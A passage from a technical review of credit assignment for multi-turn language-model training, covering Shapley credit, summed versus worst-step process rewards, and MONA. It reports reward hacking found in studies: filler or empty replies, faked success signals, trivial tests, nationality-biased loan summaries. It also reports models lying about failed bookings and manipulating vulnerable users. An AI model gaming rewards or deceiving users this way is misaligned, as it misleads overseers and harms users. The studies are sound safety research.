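These are average reward-model scores over five runs. When other language models judged the outputs, SCAR beat standard training 61.2% of the time on summaries and 56.3% of the time on answers to instructions. The result is good evidence that how credit is split matters when the total is fixed, but not that the total should be fixed, because all three methods have the same total.

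Cao and colleagues also prove that their method preserves the optimal policy, which follows from the unchanged totals. But an early span's Shapley credit depends on what the policy writes later, so training on the return-to-go can still mislead, as in the earlier example with the question and the fix. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Garakani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for a method that divides a response's advantage among segments of its text.

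Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, remove an action by replacing it with a draw from a baseline policy, so they never leave a blank. If the draw matches the original action, they keep the recorded continuation, including its chance events. If it differs, they simulate what follows. The credits sum to the actual return minus the return when every action is drawn afresh from the baseline policy. Training counts each action's credit together with the credits of later actions.

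This preserves the optimal policy in fewer cases than the paper suggests. If the baseline policy is fixed, the subtracted return has the same average whatever the agent does, so policies keep the same ranking. But Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the baseline, so the actual and subtracted returns have the same average, and the expected sum of credits is zero for every policy.

Training could still work if the gradient were correct. The paper's proof shows that it is correct when every action is weighted by the sum of all credits, but doesn't establish this when each action is weighted by its own credit, or by its own plus later ones. For the half-and-half support agent, giving a fix raises the expected outcome by 0.55 on average. By my calculation, it raises the second turn's credit by about 0.41 and the first turn's by about 0.14. The return-to-go at the second turn includes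 only the 0.41, so in this case the update has the right sign but is a quarter too small.

The experiments used small artificial environments and no language models. In one, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and every step added random noise. The method succeeded in all runs, while the basic policy gradient succeeded in about 58% and PPO, a widely used refinement, in 5%. The method needed a second simulated run for each episode. In another environment, it needed 16 extra runs per episode and didn't reduce the total amount of simulation. The credits seem most useful when few actions matter and luck strongly affects the outcome.

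### Replies to a turn that is gone

Removing a turn is awkward because later turns usually reply to earlier ones. When *SAVOIR* removes Mia's improved offer, it keeps her closing line, "Great, let's get started then", so she agrees to a plan that nobody proposed. The drop in score from 8.0 to 6.8 may reflect both the loss of the offer and her partner's confusion. Removing turns this way could give too much credit to any utterance that later ones mention, whether or not it helped.

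Scoring text with blanks in it has a similar problem. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reward model can meaningfully score incomplete text, and that this assumption may not hold when a program checks only the final answer. Reordering reasoning steps can also put a conclusion before its premises.

Leftover text can hide a turn's contribution as well. Suppose the support agent asks which light on the router is red, and the answer leads it to say "Replace the grey cable." The conversation succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose also that a few customers hang up when they get a question, so that naming the right cable immediately would succeed 95% of the time. If the agent normally asks in half of its conversations and always gives a fix, the question's leave-one-out credit could be any of these:

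| Without the question | Success | Question's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the exact wording of the fix | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Let the agent choose whether to ask, then continue | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Forbid the question and let the agent guess | 0.3 | +0.6 |

In the top row, the agent keeps what it learned from the question, so the question looks slightly harmful. SHARP makes this kind of comparison when it masks a worker but preserves the other agents' interactions. The middle row is usually the relevant one for training, because it compares asking with what the policy would otherwise do. The bottom row measures how much the agent depends on being able to ask, which is a different but legitimate thing to measure.

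Zhang's survey calls such a rule the comparison protocol. Li and colleagues illustrate its effect with a simulated agent that fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. Nearly every step gets similar credit when the baseline is random behaviour, but for the same 13 steps, those after the door get almost none when the baseline is an agent that already knows the way and ignores walls.

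Zhang also argues that text logs alone may not show whether a turn's credit is positive or negative. Suppose a company's agent has always asked about the light before giving a fix, and 90% of conversations succeeded. If a guess would have worked 30% of the time, asking raised the chance of success by 0.6. If nearly all customers have the same faulty cable and a guess would have worked 95% of the time, asking lowered it by 0.05. The logs would be identical in both cases, so the company could not tell from them which is true.

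Even when logs include conversations without the question, comparing them can give the wrong estimate of its effect. Suppose the agent asks only when a diagnostic signal, which the log doesn't record, indicates a difficult fault. Asking raises the success rate on difficult faults from 30% to 60%, while easy faults are solved 90% of the time without a question. In the logs, conversations with the question therefore succeed less often, 60% against 90%, even though asking helps. To measure the effect of asking, the company would have to omit the question at random in some conversations, or return to that point and try both options. Simulated customers make this easier, as in *SAVOIR*, but the credit is then only as accurate as the simulation. Requiring the credits to sum to the outcome wouldn't settle which method to use, since each can produce credits with the correct sum.

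### A test that changes the sum

No experiment in this section varies only the requirement that credits sum to the outcome. The closest is a comparison by Yu and colleagues, who tried four ways of turning a conversation's goal score G into credits:

- Direct: each utterance gets G times its importance, with no fixed total.
- Scaled: the same credits, divided so that they sum to G.
- Singular: the most important utterance gets all of G.
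- Uniform: every utterance gets the same credit. (The main text gives each one G, but the appendix divides G equally.)

They tested each reward model in two ways. In one, they used it to train an agent. In the other, they left the imitation agent unchanged and used the reward model to pick the best of several candidate replies. The goal scores were:

| Credit | Trained agent, hard set | Trained agent, all scenarios | Picking replies, hard set |
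|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent only | 6.76 | 7.80 | 6.76 |
| Uniform | 5.61 | 6.76 | 6.79 |
| Singular | 6.64 | 7.72 | 7.07 |
| Scaled | 6.74 | 7.97 | 7.20 |
| Direct | 7.21 | 8.11 | 6.97 |

Agents trained on direct credit outscored those trained on scaled credit by 0.47 points on the hard set and 0.14 overall. Yu and colleagues conclude that fewer constraints let GPT-4o make better use of its social reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scaled credits start from the same judgements and the division happens afterwards.

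A more likely explanation is that dividing makes the credits harder to predict. Suppose two conversations both score 8 and open with the same good offer, which has an importance of 1. In one, nothing else matters, and the offer gets 8 under both methods. In the other, three later utterances are equally important, so the offer still gets 8 under direct credit but only 2 under scaled credit. The reward model scores the offer from the conversation so far, which doesn't show how many important utterances will follow. Scaled credit is also higher for utterances after which little else matters, even if a longer conversation would have gone equally well.

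The scaled reward model was better than the direct one at picking replies, 7.20 to 6.97, which is the opposite of what this explanation alone would predict. The results also diverged for the reward model that combined goal, relationship and knowledge, which produced the best trained agent, at 7.81, but scored only 6.85 when picking replies. Either the tests measure different abilities or the results are too noisy to rank methods this close together.

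Dividing also makes the labels smaller on average, which can affect how a reward model learns. When Yu and colleagues combine several scores, they first rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. If they had done this within each conversation here, the direct and scaled labels would have been identical, and the whole difference would have been due to chance. A cleaner test would shrink all the direct labels by one constant factor, so that their average size matched that of the scaled labels, and repeat each training run several times.

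## What goes wrong when step scores are summed without a fixed total?

Yu and colleagues' direct credits had no fixed total, but each was a fraction of the conversation's score, so every turn in a conversation that scored zero got no credit. A process reward model instead scores each step by the step's own quality. Training then maximises the sum of these scores, which is not tied to the outcome.

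Suppose a model can solve a maths problem in three useful steps that score 0.5 each. It can also write ten harmless steps, such as restating the question, that score 0.2 each and solve nothing. The useful steps total 1.5 and the harmless ones total 2.0, so training favours the harmless ones. A bonus of 1 for a correct answer raises the solution to 2.5, but thirteen harmless steps total 2.6. Even a model that solves the problem gains another 0.2 for every harmless step it adds.

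Subtracting a constant from every score can fix this or create the opposite problem. If we subtract 0.3, the useful steps total 0.6, the harmless ones total −1.0, and the model learns to solve the problem. If we subtract 0.6, the useful steps total −0.3 and an empty response scores highest. The constant would make no difference if all responses had the same number of steps, but when the model chooses the number, the position of zero determines whether adding steps raises the total.

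### A total of 146 points

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this inflation in a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Training on correct final answers alone raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the summed scores of a process reward model, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data.

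In one response, the model began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response earned 146 points, while a correct answer was worth only 5.

Filler scored well partly because of how Gao and colleagues labelled the training data. They counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. Filler rarely prevents this, so it usually gets the same label as the work before it. Each step's score reflects how good the solution is so far, so summing the scores rewards the same progress again at every step.

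### Judging a solution by its worst step

Developers also use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, and there they often judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, apply the same rule to training. Their method, PURE, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big]$$

where rᵢ is the process reward model's score for step i. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero. To approximate this, PURE replaces each score with

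$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight, and the weights sum to 1 across all steps. Low scores get more weight, and as the temperature T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all of it. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1 and left the rest of the training code unchanged, so the code still adds up the rewards.

In the example, each of the three useful steps now earns 0.5/3 and each of the ten harmless steps earns 0.2/10. The useful steps therefore have the higher total, 0.5 compared with 0.2. Adding one harmless step to the three useful ones lowers their total to 0.24.

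Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged the correctness of individual reasoning steps. They then trained three open models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. One version used only the process scores, one used only verified final answers, and one used process scores throughout plus verified answers for a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

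| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Verified answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Worst-step scores only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Worst-step scores and some verified answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With ordinary summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not it included verified answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30, compared with 39.5 for the untrained model. The worst-step versions remained stable for more than 200 steps. On one of the tests, they reached the same accuracy as training on verified answers in about 30% as many steps.

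The gap between summing and taking the worst step is too large to be due to chance in the tests. The lead of 53.3 over 49.3 is less certain, because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems on which accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four tests, the two versions average 46.0 and 45.4, and training on verified answers alone averages 45.3.

### Thinking without solving, one giant step and empty replies

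Models trained on summed scores learned to plan without calculating. They described which identities to apply but never substituted the numbers. One response in the paper has three planning steps, which score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and then six steps of calculation, four of which score below zero. The scores sum to 2.54, but they would have totaled 3.61 if the response had stopped after the fourth step. Under the worst-step rule at T = 0.1, the same response scores −0.66, close to its lowest step score of −0.70.

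Another failure occurred when Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step response loses 1.0 in total, while a one-step response loses 0.1. The process reward model used blank lines to identify steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into one step. The researchers fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length, which is the same for all responses.

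When the worst-step version used no verified answers, its share of correct answers dropped sharply at about step 270, while the process reward kept rising. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores with no information about whether a solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on process scores alone. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so the 49.3 does not reflect the decline.

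Empty replies are a natural way to exploit a minimum, because deleting a step can never lower it. Verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiments, but training still collapsed at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores. Long, repetitive responses had begun to pass the answer check, and the model learned to produce them within five updates.

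### PURE still adds up

Despite the title *Stop Summation*, PURE's transformed rewards satisfy a sum-to-total constraint. They sum to a weighted average of the original scores, which is close to the worst score when T is small. Unlike an ordinary sum of step scores, this total stays within the range of a single step's score, however many steps the model writes.

The experiment is strong evidence against maximising a sum of step scores that has no fixed total. It isn't evidence against requiring credits to sum to a fixed total, because only the method that worked comes close to meeting that requirement. But the total in PURE is the process reward model's lowest step score, not the true outcome. Fixing the total stopped the model from getting more reward by adding steps, but the model could still exploit mistakes in the total, as the empty replies show.

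It is harder to tell whether the minimum was the right total, because Cheng and colleagues did not test a plain average, which is equally bounded. Their closest test varied the temperature T, since a high T gives all steps nearly equal weight. On Qwen2.5-7B with some verified answers, average accuracy after 230 training steps was 42.8 at T = 0.01, 45.6 at T = 0.1 and 42.8 at T = 1. At T = 1, the response with three planning steps would earn −0.14, about midway between its worst score of −0.70 and its average of 0.28. Training at T = 1 did as well as at T = 0.01, where the total is nearly the exact minimum, and both beat the untrained model's 38.6, so a bounded total seems to have mattered more than using the minimum exactly.

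### Rewarding changes in a score

If a score measures how good the solution is so far, we can reward each step by how much it changes that score, as SPA-RL does with its progress scores. The rewards then sum to the final score minus the initial one. Filler steps that leave the score unchanged get zero reward, so adding more of them doesn't raise the total.

Gao and colleagues' Delta method reverses the direction. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the answer check covers it. If sₖ is the score after step k, the process rewards for a solution of K steps sum to

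$$(s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3) + \dots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} = s_1$$

The total is the first step's score plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps there are. Training credits each step only with rewards from that step onwards, which sum to the step's own score plus the reward for the answer. A step therefore gains no extra process credit overall when the next one is worse, even though its immediate reward is higher. The score sₖ is subtracted one step earlier, so the subtraction doesn't affect what the model learns at step k. If training used the full total for every step, all process scores after the first would cancel and the model would learn nothing from them. Delta therefore combines single-turn optimisation of the process score with ordinary training on the outcome.

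Gao and colleagues' other method, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$\min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Under Clip, good steps earn zero and poor ones lose points, so extra steps can't raise the total. This puts an upper limit on the total but doesn't fix it. Since every step risks a loss, Clip also favours short responses, and the reward for correct answers has to counteract this.

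On the small model, accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for training on correct answers alone. Both methods prevented the collapse, but the process scores then added little. Across six models, using both methods together beat training on correct answers alone on nearly every measure, mostly by small margins. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the two methods among the remedies for repetition and excessive length.

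### Progress towards a known answer

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the forward version to agents that search the web before answering a question. Its method, IGPO, needs no separate reward model. It scores each search by the resulting change in the probability that the policy itself assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. It scores the final turn from 0 to 1 by how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one.

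Suppose the probability starts at 0.1 and three searches move it to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.6. The searches earn 0.2, −0.05 and 0.35, which sum to 0.5. If the agent then answers correctly, the total is 1.5. Another search that finds nothing new would earn zero.

This total is bounded, but it depends on more than the outcome. An agent that makes the correct answer likely and then gives a wrong one still keeps its 0.5. For the total to equal the outcome minus a constant, the last turn's score would also have to subtract the final probability of 0.6, as potential-based shaping requires.

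Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the reward on seven question-answering datasets:

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The gains are especially useful when all attempts at a question fail, because the final answers then all score the same and GRPO can't learn from them. The experiment shows that rewarding these gains helps, but it doesn't show that the cancellation helps, because no version rewarded the probability itself instead of its change.

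IGPO also disturbs the cancellation by normalising the rewards before using them. It pools all the rewards for a question, subtracts their mean from each, and divides by their standard deviation. If the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the reward for a search that finds nothing goes from 0 to −0.5, so the total again depends on the number of turns. PURE's baseline had the same problem when it subtracted an average from every step. The effect in IGPO may be useful if searches use a lot of resources, but it comes from the normalisation, not from measuring those resources.

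A related problem is that the size of a turn's credit varies with its position, because an early turn's credit sums many normalised gains and a late turn's sums few. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares each gain only with gains at the same turn number, then divides the accumulated sum by the square root of the number of terms. It improved on existing methods by 1.75 points on questions that require several facts and by 1.69 on simpler ones. This method makes credits comparable in size, but they no longer sum to the change in probability.

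*CIGPO* (2026) measures changes in the logarithm of the probability under a frozen copy of the model, so the scale doesn't shift as the policy learns. Because of the logarithm, a search that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gets as much credit as one that raises it from 0.1 to 1. *CIGPO* does not add later turns' rewards to a turn's credit, so a search that is useful only because it leads to a later one may receive almost none.

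### Totals that are not sums

Other fields have long had outcomes that depend on the best or worst moment. A route through a network is only as fast as its slowest link, and *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer* (2020) notes that this bottleneck is hard to divide into immediate rewards. It therefore trains the agent to predict the bottleneck of the remaining route. In drug discovery, the best molecule found may be all that matters, so *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) maximises the expected highest reward in a trajectory.

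In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the next reward plus the value of what follows. In 2023, Cui and Yu proposed replacing the addition with another operation, such as taking the smaller of the two. Nägele, Olle and colleagues point out in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this works only for some objectives and only when actions have predictable results.

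The right choice can depend on earlier rewards. Suppose the outcome is the lowest score in a conversation. A safe reply always scores 0.5, while an ambitious one scores 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 otherwise. If the lowest score so far is 0.9, the ambitious reply is better because it gives an expected minimum of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. If it is 0.5, the safe reply is better because it keeps the minimum at 0.5, while the ambitious one gives an expected minimum of 0.44. An agent that doesn't keep track of the lowest score can't choose correctly in both cases.

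Nägele and colleagues add this information to the state and reward each step with the change in the total so far. This is credit by order of appearance, applied to scores. The method works for any function of the rewards, and standard algorithms can then be used. For a minimum, the state only has to include the lowest score so far, and a step after the first earns zero unless it sets a new low. For an average, the state has to include the number of rewards and their sum.

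Rewarding the change in the minimum also avoids a flaw in PURE. Suppose the first of two steps scores 0.5. If the second scores 0.9, PURE gives it a reward of 0.02, because the first step is the worst. If the second scores 0.4, it becomes the worst step and its reward rises to 0.29, even though the total reward falls from 0.51 to 0.43. The second step gets a higher reward for being worse, as a bad turn did in the earlier example of a rating dominated by the worst turn. Rewarding the change in the minimum gives the second step 0 if it scores 0.9 and −0.1 if it scores 0.4. PURE's flaw matters less when errors score below zero, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' example, because a clearly wrong step then gets a negative reward.

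Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, extend Cui and Yu's approach to many other totals. Each needs a starting value, a rule for updating it with each new reward, and sometimes a final calculation, such as dividing a running sum by a count. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft to land under five totals, keeping the rewards for each step the same. The ordinary sum produced balanced landings. The maximum led to aggressive thrusting and more crashes, and the minimum led to a cautious descent. With the sum minus the variance, the craft stayed in the air, because landing and crashing both produce large rewards, which raise the variance. The choice of total can therefore matter as much as the rewards, although neither Tang and colleagues' experiments nor Nägele and colleagues' involved language models.

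### When a later turn repairs the error

A worst-step total suits a proof, where one uncorrected error makes the conclusion unreliable. It is wrong when a later turn can repair the error. Suppose an agent writes a program and revises it three times, and the four versions pass 60%, 20%, 60% and 100% of the tests. Here are four ways to reward the turns:

| Reward | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Sum |
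|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Change since the last turn | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Gain over the best so far | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Change in the worst so far | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The last three rows sum to the final, highest and lowest scores. If the total is the lowest score, the agent earns nothing for repairing its program, because later turns can't raise the lowest score above 0.2. This rule also penalises a maths solution in which the model notices a mistake and corrects it. The final score is the natural total if the customer receives the last version, and the highest score is right if the agent can return to its best version. None of these totals would be enough for a customer whose rating follows the peak-end rule.

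Liao, Chen and Tang (2026), in *TCPO*, study this kind of repeated revision. They distinguish a turn's score, which measures the quality of the current answer, from its credit, which measures how the turn changed the course of the work. Repeating a correct answer gets a high score without achieving anything new, while a failed attempt may reveal what needs fixing. Their method, TCPO, starts from the gain over the best score so far and adds several adjustments:

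- After a success, a turn earns a little for preserving the correct answer and loses credit for breaking it.
- A turn that brings no improvement before the first success gets the best score reached later, minus the average for comparable turns in other attempts at the problem.
- For the least predictable of these turns, TCPO generates eight alternative responses from the same point. If their scores vary, it uses the turn's advantage over them instead.

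The gains over the best score sum to the highest score, but the complete credits don't, and TCPO then normalises them among turns with the same number. Liao and colleagues tested the components separately on an 8-billion-parameter model. These are the percentages of problems for which at least one turn in eight attempts was correct:

| Credit | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome for every turn | 56.6 | 27.9 |
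| Turn's own score | 59.0 | 30.3 |
| Change since the last turn | 59.8 | 30.4 |
| Gain over the best so far, with rewards for preserving success | 62.2 | 31.5 |
| The same, plus credit for later improvement | 63.4 | 31.7 |
| Full TCPO | 65.2 | 32.2 |

Replacing raw scores with changes in scores made almost no difference for Liao and colleagues, although raw scores had ruined training for Gao and colleagues and for Cheng and colleagues. This is probably because Liao and colleagues fixed the number of turns during training, at three for maths and five for programming, and continued even after a correct answer, so the agent couldn't raise its total score by adding turns.

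The larger improvement came from comparing each turn with the best earlier one, but the same change also introduced rewards for preserving success and penalties for losing it. The test also favours this approach, because it counts a problem as solved if any turn was correct, even if the agent later broke its own answer.

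## Should an early turn be rewarded for a later outcome at all?

Shapley credit and return decomposition both divide credit for the whole outcome among the turns before it. A clarifying question therefore gets some credit for the fix that follows. An early turn also gets some credit if all it does is make a failed conversation look like a success.

### Looking ahead before scoring a reply

Developers often train conversational models on ratings of single replies. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that this encourages models to answer vague requests straight away. In one of their examples, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a program that also lowercases the text and deletes common words, which the user never requested. Another asks about such details first. A rating for helpfulness favours the program. A reward for solving the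 task gives both replies zero, because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. The question scores much higher when the reward includes the next few turns.

CollabLLM does this by simulating how the conversation might continue. In the notation used earlier, the reward for the response aₜ after the history hₜ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\;\big|\;h_t, a_t\big]$$

The final score R combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Another language model plays a user with a hidden goal, and the simulation stops after a few turns to save computation.

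Every reply's reward is the full expected outcome, so the rewards in a long, successful conversation add up to many times its score. This does no harm, because training compares each reply with other replies to the same history. If the support agent always gives a fix, asking its question earns 0.9 and not asking earns 0.3. The difference, 0.6, is how much the question raises the expected outcome.

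Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in several ways. These are the results for the version that learned from pairs of replies during simulated conversations:

| Measure | Starting model | Same model, prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
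| Maths problems solved (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity when editing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The gains in task success are modest in absolute terms. The jump in interactivity is less surprising, because the training reward already included a similar rating. In a separate comparison on document editing, rewards based on the next one to three turns worked better than rewards based only on the immediate reply.

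The best evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% sooner than with the starting model. Among its users, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the starting model. The benefits of training with simulated users therefore carried over to real users.

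The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a test that mixes ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses this problem by varying how many exchanges the assistant may use in training, then measuring both the burden on real users and the quality of the result.

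A question is also worth little if the model makes poor use of the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the remaining bottleneck in question answering is producing the right answer after the clarification. If the same were true in the running example, the question and the fix together would succeed less than 90% of the time, so the question would deserve less than 0.6.

### Comparing finished conversations

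In an earlier approach, raters compare two complete conversations. The reason, according to Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, is that a rater can't tell whether asking for details was better than answering until they see how the user responds and what the model does next.

Shani and colleagues tested this with a small model that played a teacher and had to adapt to a simulated student. Google's Gemini Ultra took the place of human raters. They compared three kinds of feedback:

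- The rater sees two possible replies and predicts which is better for the conversation as a whole.
- The researchers continue the conversation from each reply, and the rater compares the results.
- The rater compares two whole conversations, which may differ from the start.

With the same type of training algorithm, the model that learned from whole conversations beat the other two in about 60% of comparisons. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the whole-conversation model beat the model trained on predictions 54.8% of the time, and a larger version won 82%. Shani and colleagues suggest that one reply's effect on a whole conversation is hard to predict, and that estimates based on continuations go out of date as the policy changes.

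This is evidence that a model can learn more from observed outcomes than from forecasts. However, the rater's preferences defined success in both training and testing, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had learned to exploit the rater's mistakes.

Recent work still trains on whole conversations but adds more detailed feedback. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses GRPO with a learned user simulator and turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies.

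Rewarding every turn for the final outcome doesn't necessarily improve every turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents before and after such training by putting them in identical situations and scoring 16 possible next actions from each. The trained agent chose better actions in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid puzzle, although it completed more tasks overall. When the researchers deliberately inserted a mistake, it did better afterward in 67.3% of situations in the programming task and 65.7% in the puzzle. When they allowed only a few turns, its advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared.

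The programming score may undervalue preparation, because it counts only the tests that the program passes after that step. But the puzzle score assumes the best possible continuation, and it shows the same pattern. Training on outcomes seems to have taught these agents to recover from errors more than to avoid them. That is a problem when an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as making a payment.

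### Passing back a false success

All of this assumes the final score is right. Suppose the program that checks the customer's phone reads a status line instead of testing the connection. The agent first asks the customer to switch on a diagnostic mode, then sends a command that, in that mode, sets the line to "connected". Neither turn would raise the score alone, but together they score 1 even though the phone still doesn't work.

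Each turn gets 0.5 under Shapley credit and 1 under leave-one-out credit. The theorem about moving rewards doesn't protect against cheating here, because cheating is the best policy under this score.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. By their definition, at least two of the steps are necessary together but insufficient alone, so they are complements. The proposed solution, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on its own reward. A false success at the end then can't reinforce the steps that prepared it. To encourage useful preparation, an overseer (a person or another model) adds approval for steps that they expect to help later. In a situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

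$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. The overseer must not base this approval on what the action actually led to.

In the phone example, the request for diagnostic mode earns approval only if the overseer sees an honest use for it. If the mode is already on, though, the command still scores 1 by itself, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step.

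Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to repeat one trivial test. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower training reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

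In the second environment, the same model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan based on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent earned more by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent earned about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

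The third environment is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed released data in which ordinary training produced this trick 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

In the two language tasks, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. This is strong evidence that passing the reward back caused the cheating. But the tasks were artificial and only two steps long. The researchers also told the programming model to write bad solutions at first, so that training had something to improve.

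The extra reward that an agent forgoes under MONA isn't always worth having. In the programming task, the higher reward came from worse programs, and in the loan task, the reward above 0.4 came from discrimination. But MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered easier to detect and less dangerous.

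### Users as scorers

When users rate an agent, the agent can influence the people who score it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for plans involving drug use, violence or theft. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful behavior, the model learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else.

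Two countermeasures had limited success. Discarding conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the agent then learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved scores on public safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

These results are only partly relevant to credit for later outcomes. The therapy conversations contained a single reply, so MONA would not have prevented the manipulation. A delayed reward mattered more when the agent advised people who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, so the agent learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this setup is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten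 steps and found no clear increase in harm, but suspect their training method was too unstable to take advantage of the longer conversations.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines misalignment in models that compete for simulated audiences. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses training over several turns to reduce deception. Passing outcomes back to earlier turns can therefore encourage misalignment or reduce deception, depending on what the final score rewards.

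### What the overseer foresees

We can now compare the credits that the clarifying question would get in the running example. Suppose the agent always gives a fix, asking carries the earlier penalty of 0.4, and each turn learns only from its own credit. The overseer's approval is the improvement they expect from the question:

| Credit | If the agent asks | If it doesn't | Agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
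| Full outcome | 0.9 | 0.3 | ask |
| Shapley share | 0.35 | 0 | skip |
| Approval, expecting a fix to follow | 0.6 | 0 | ask |
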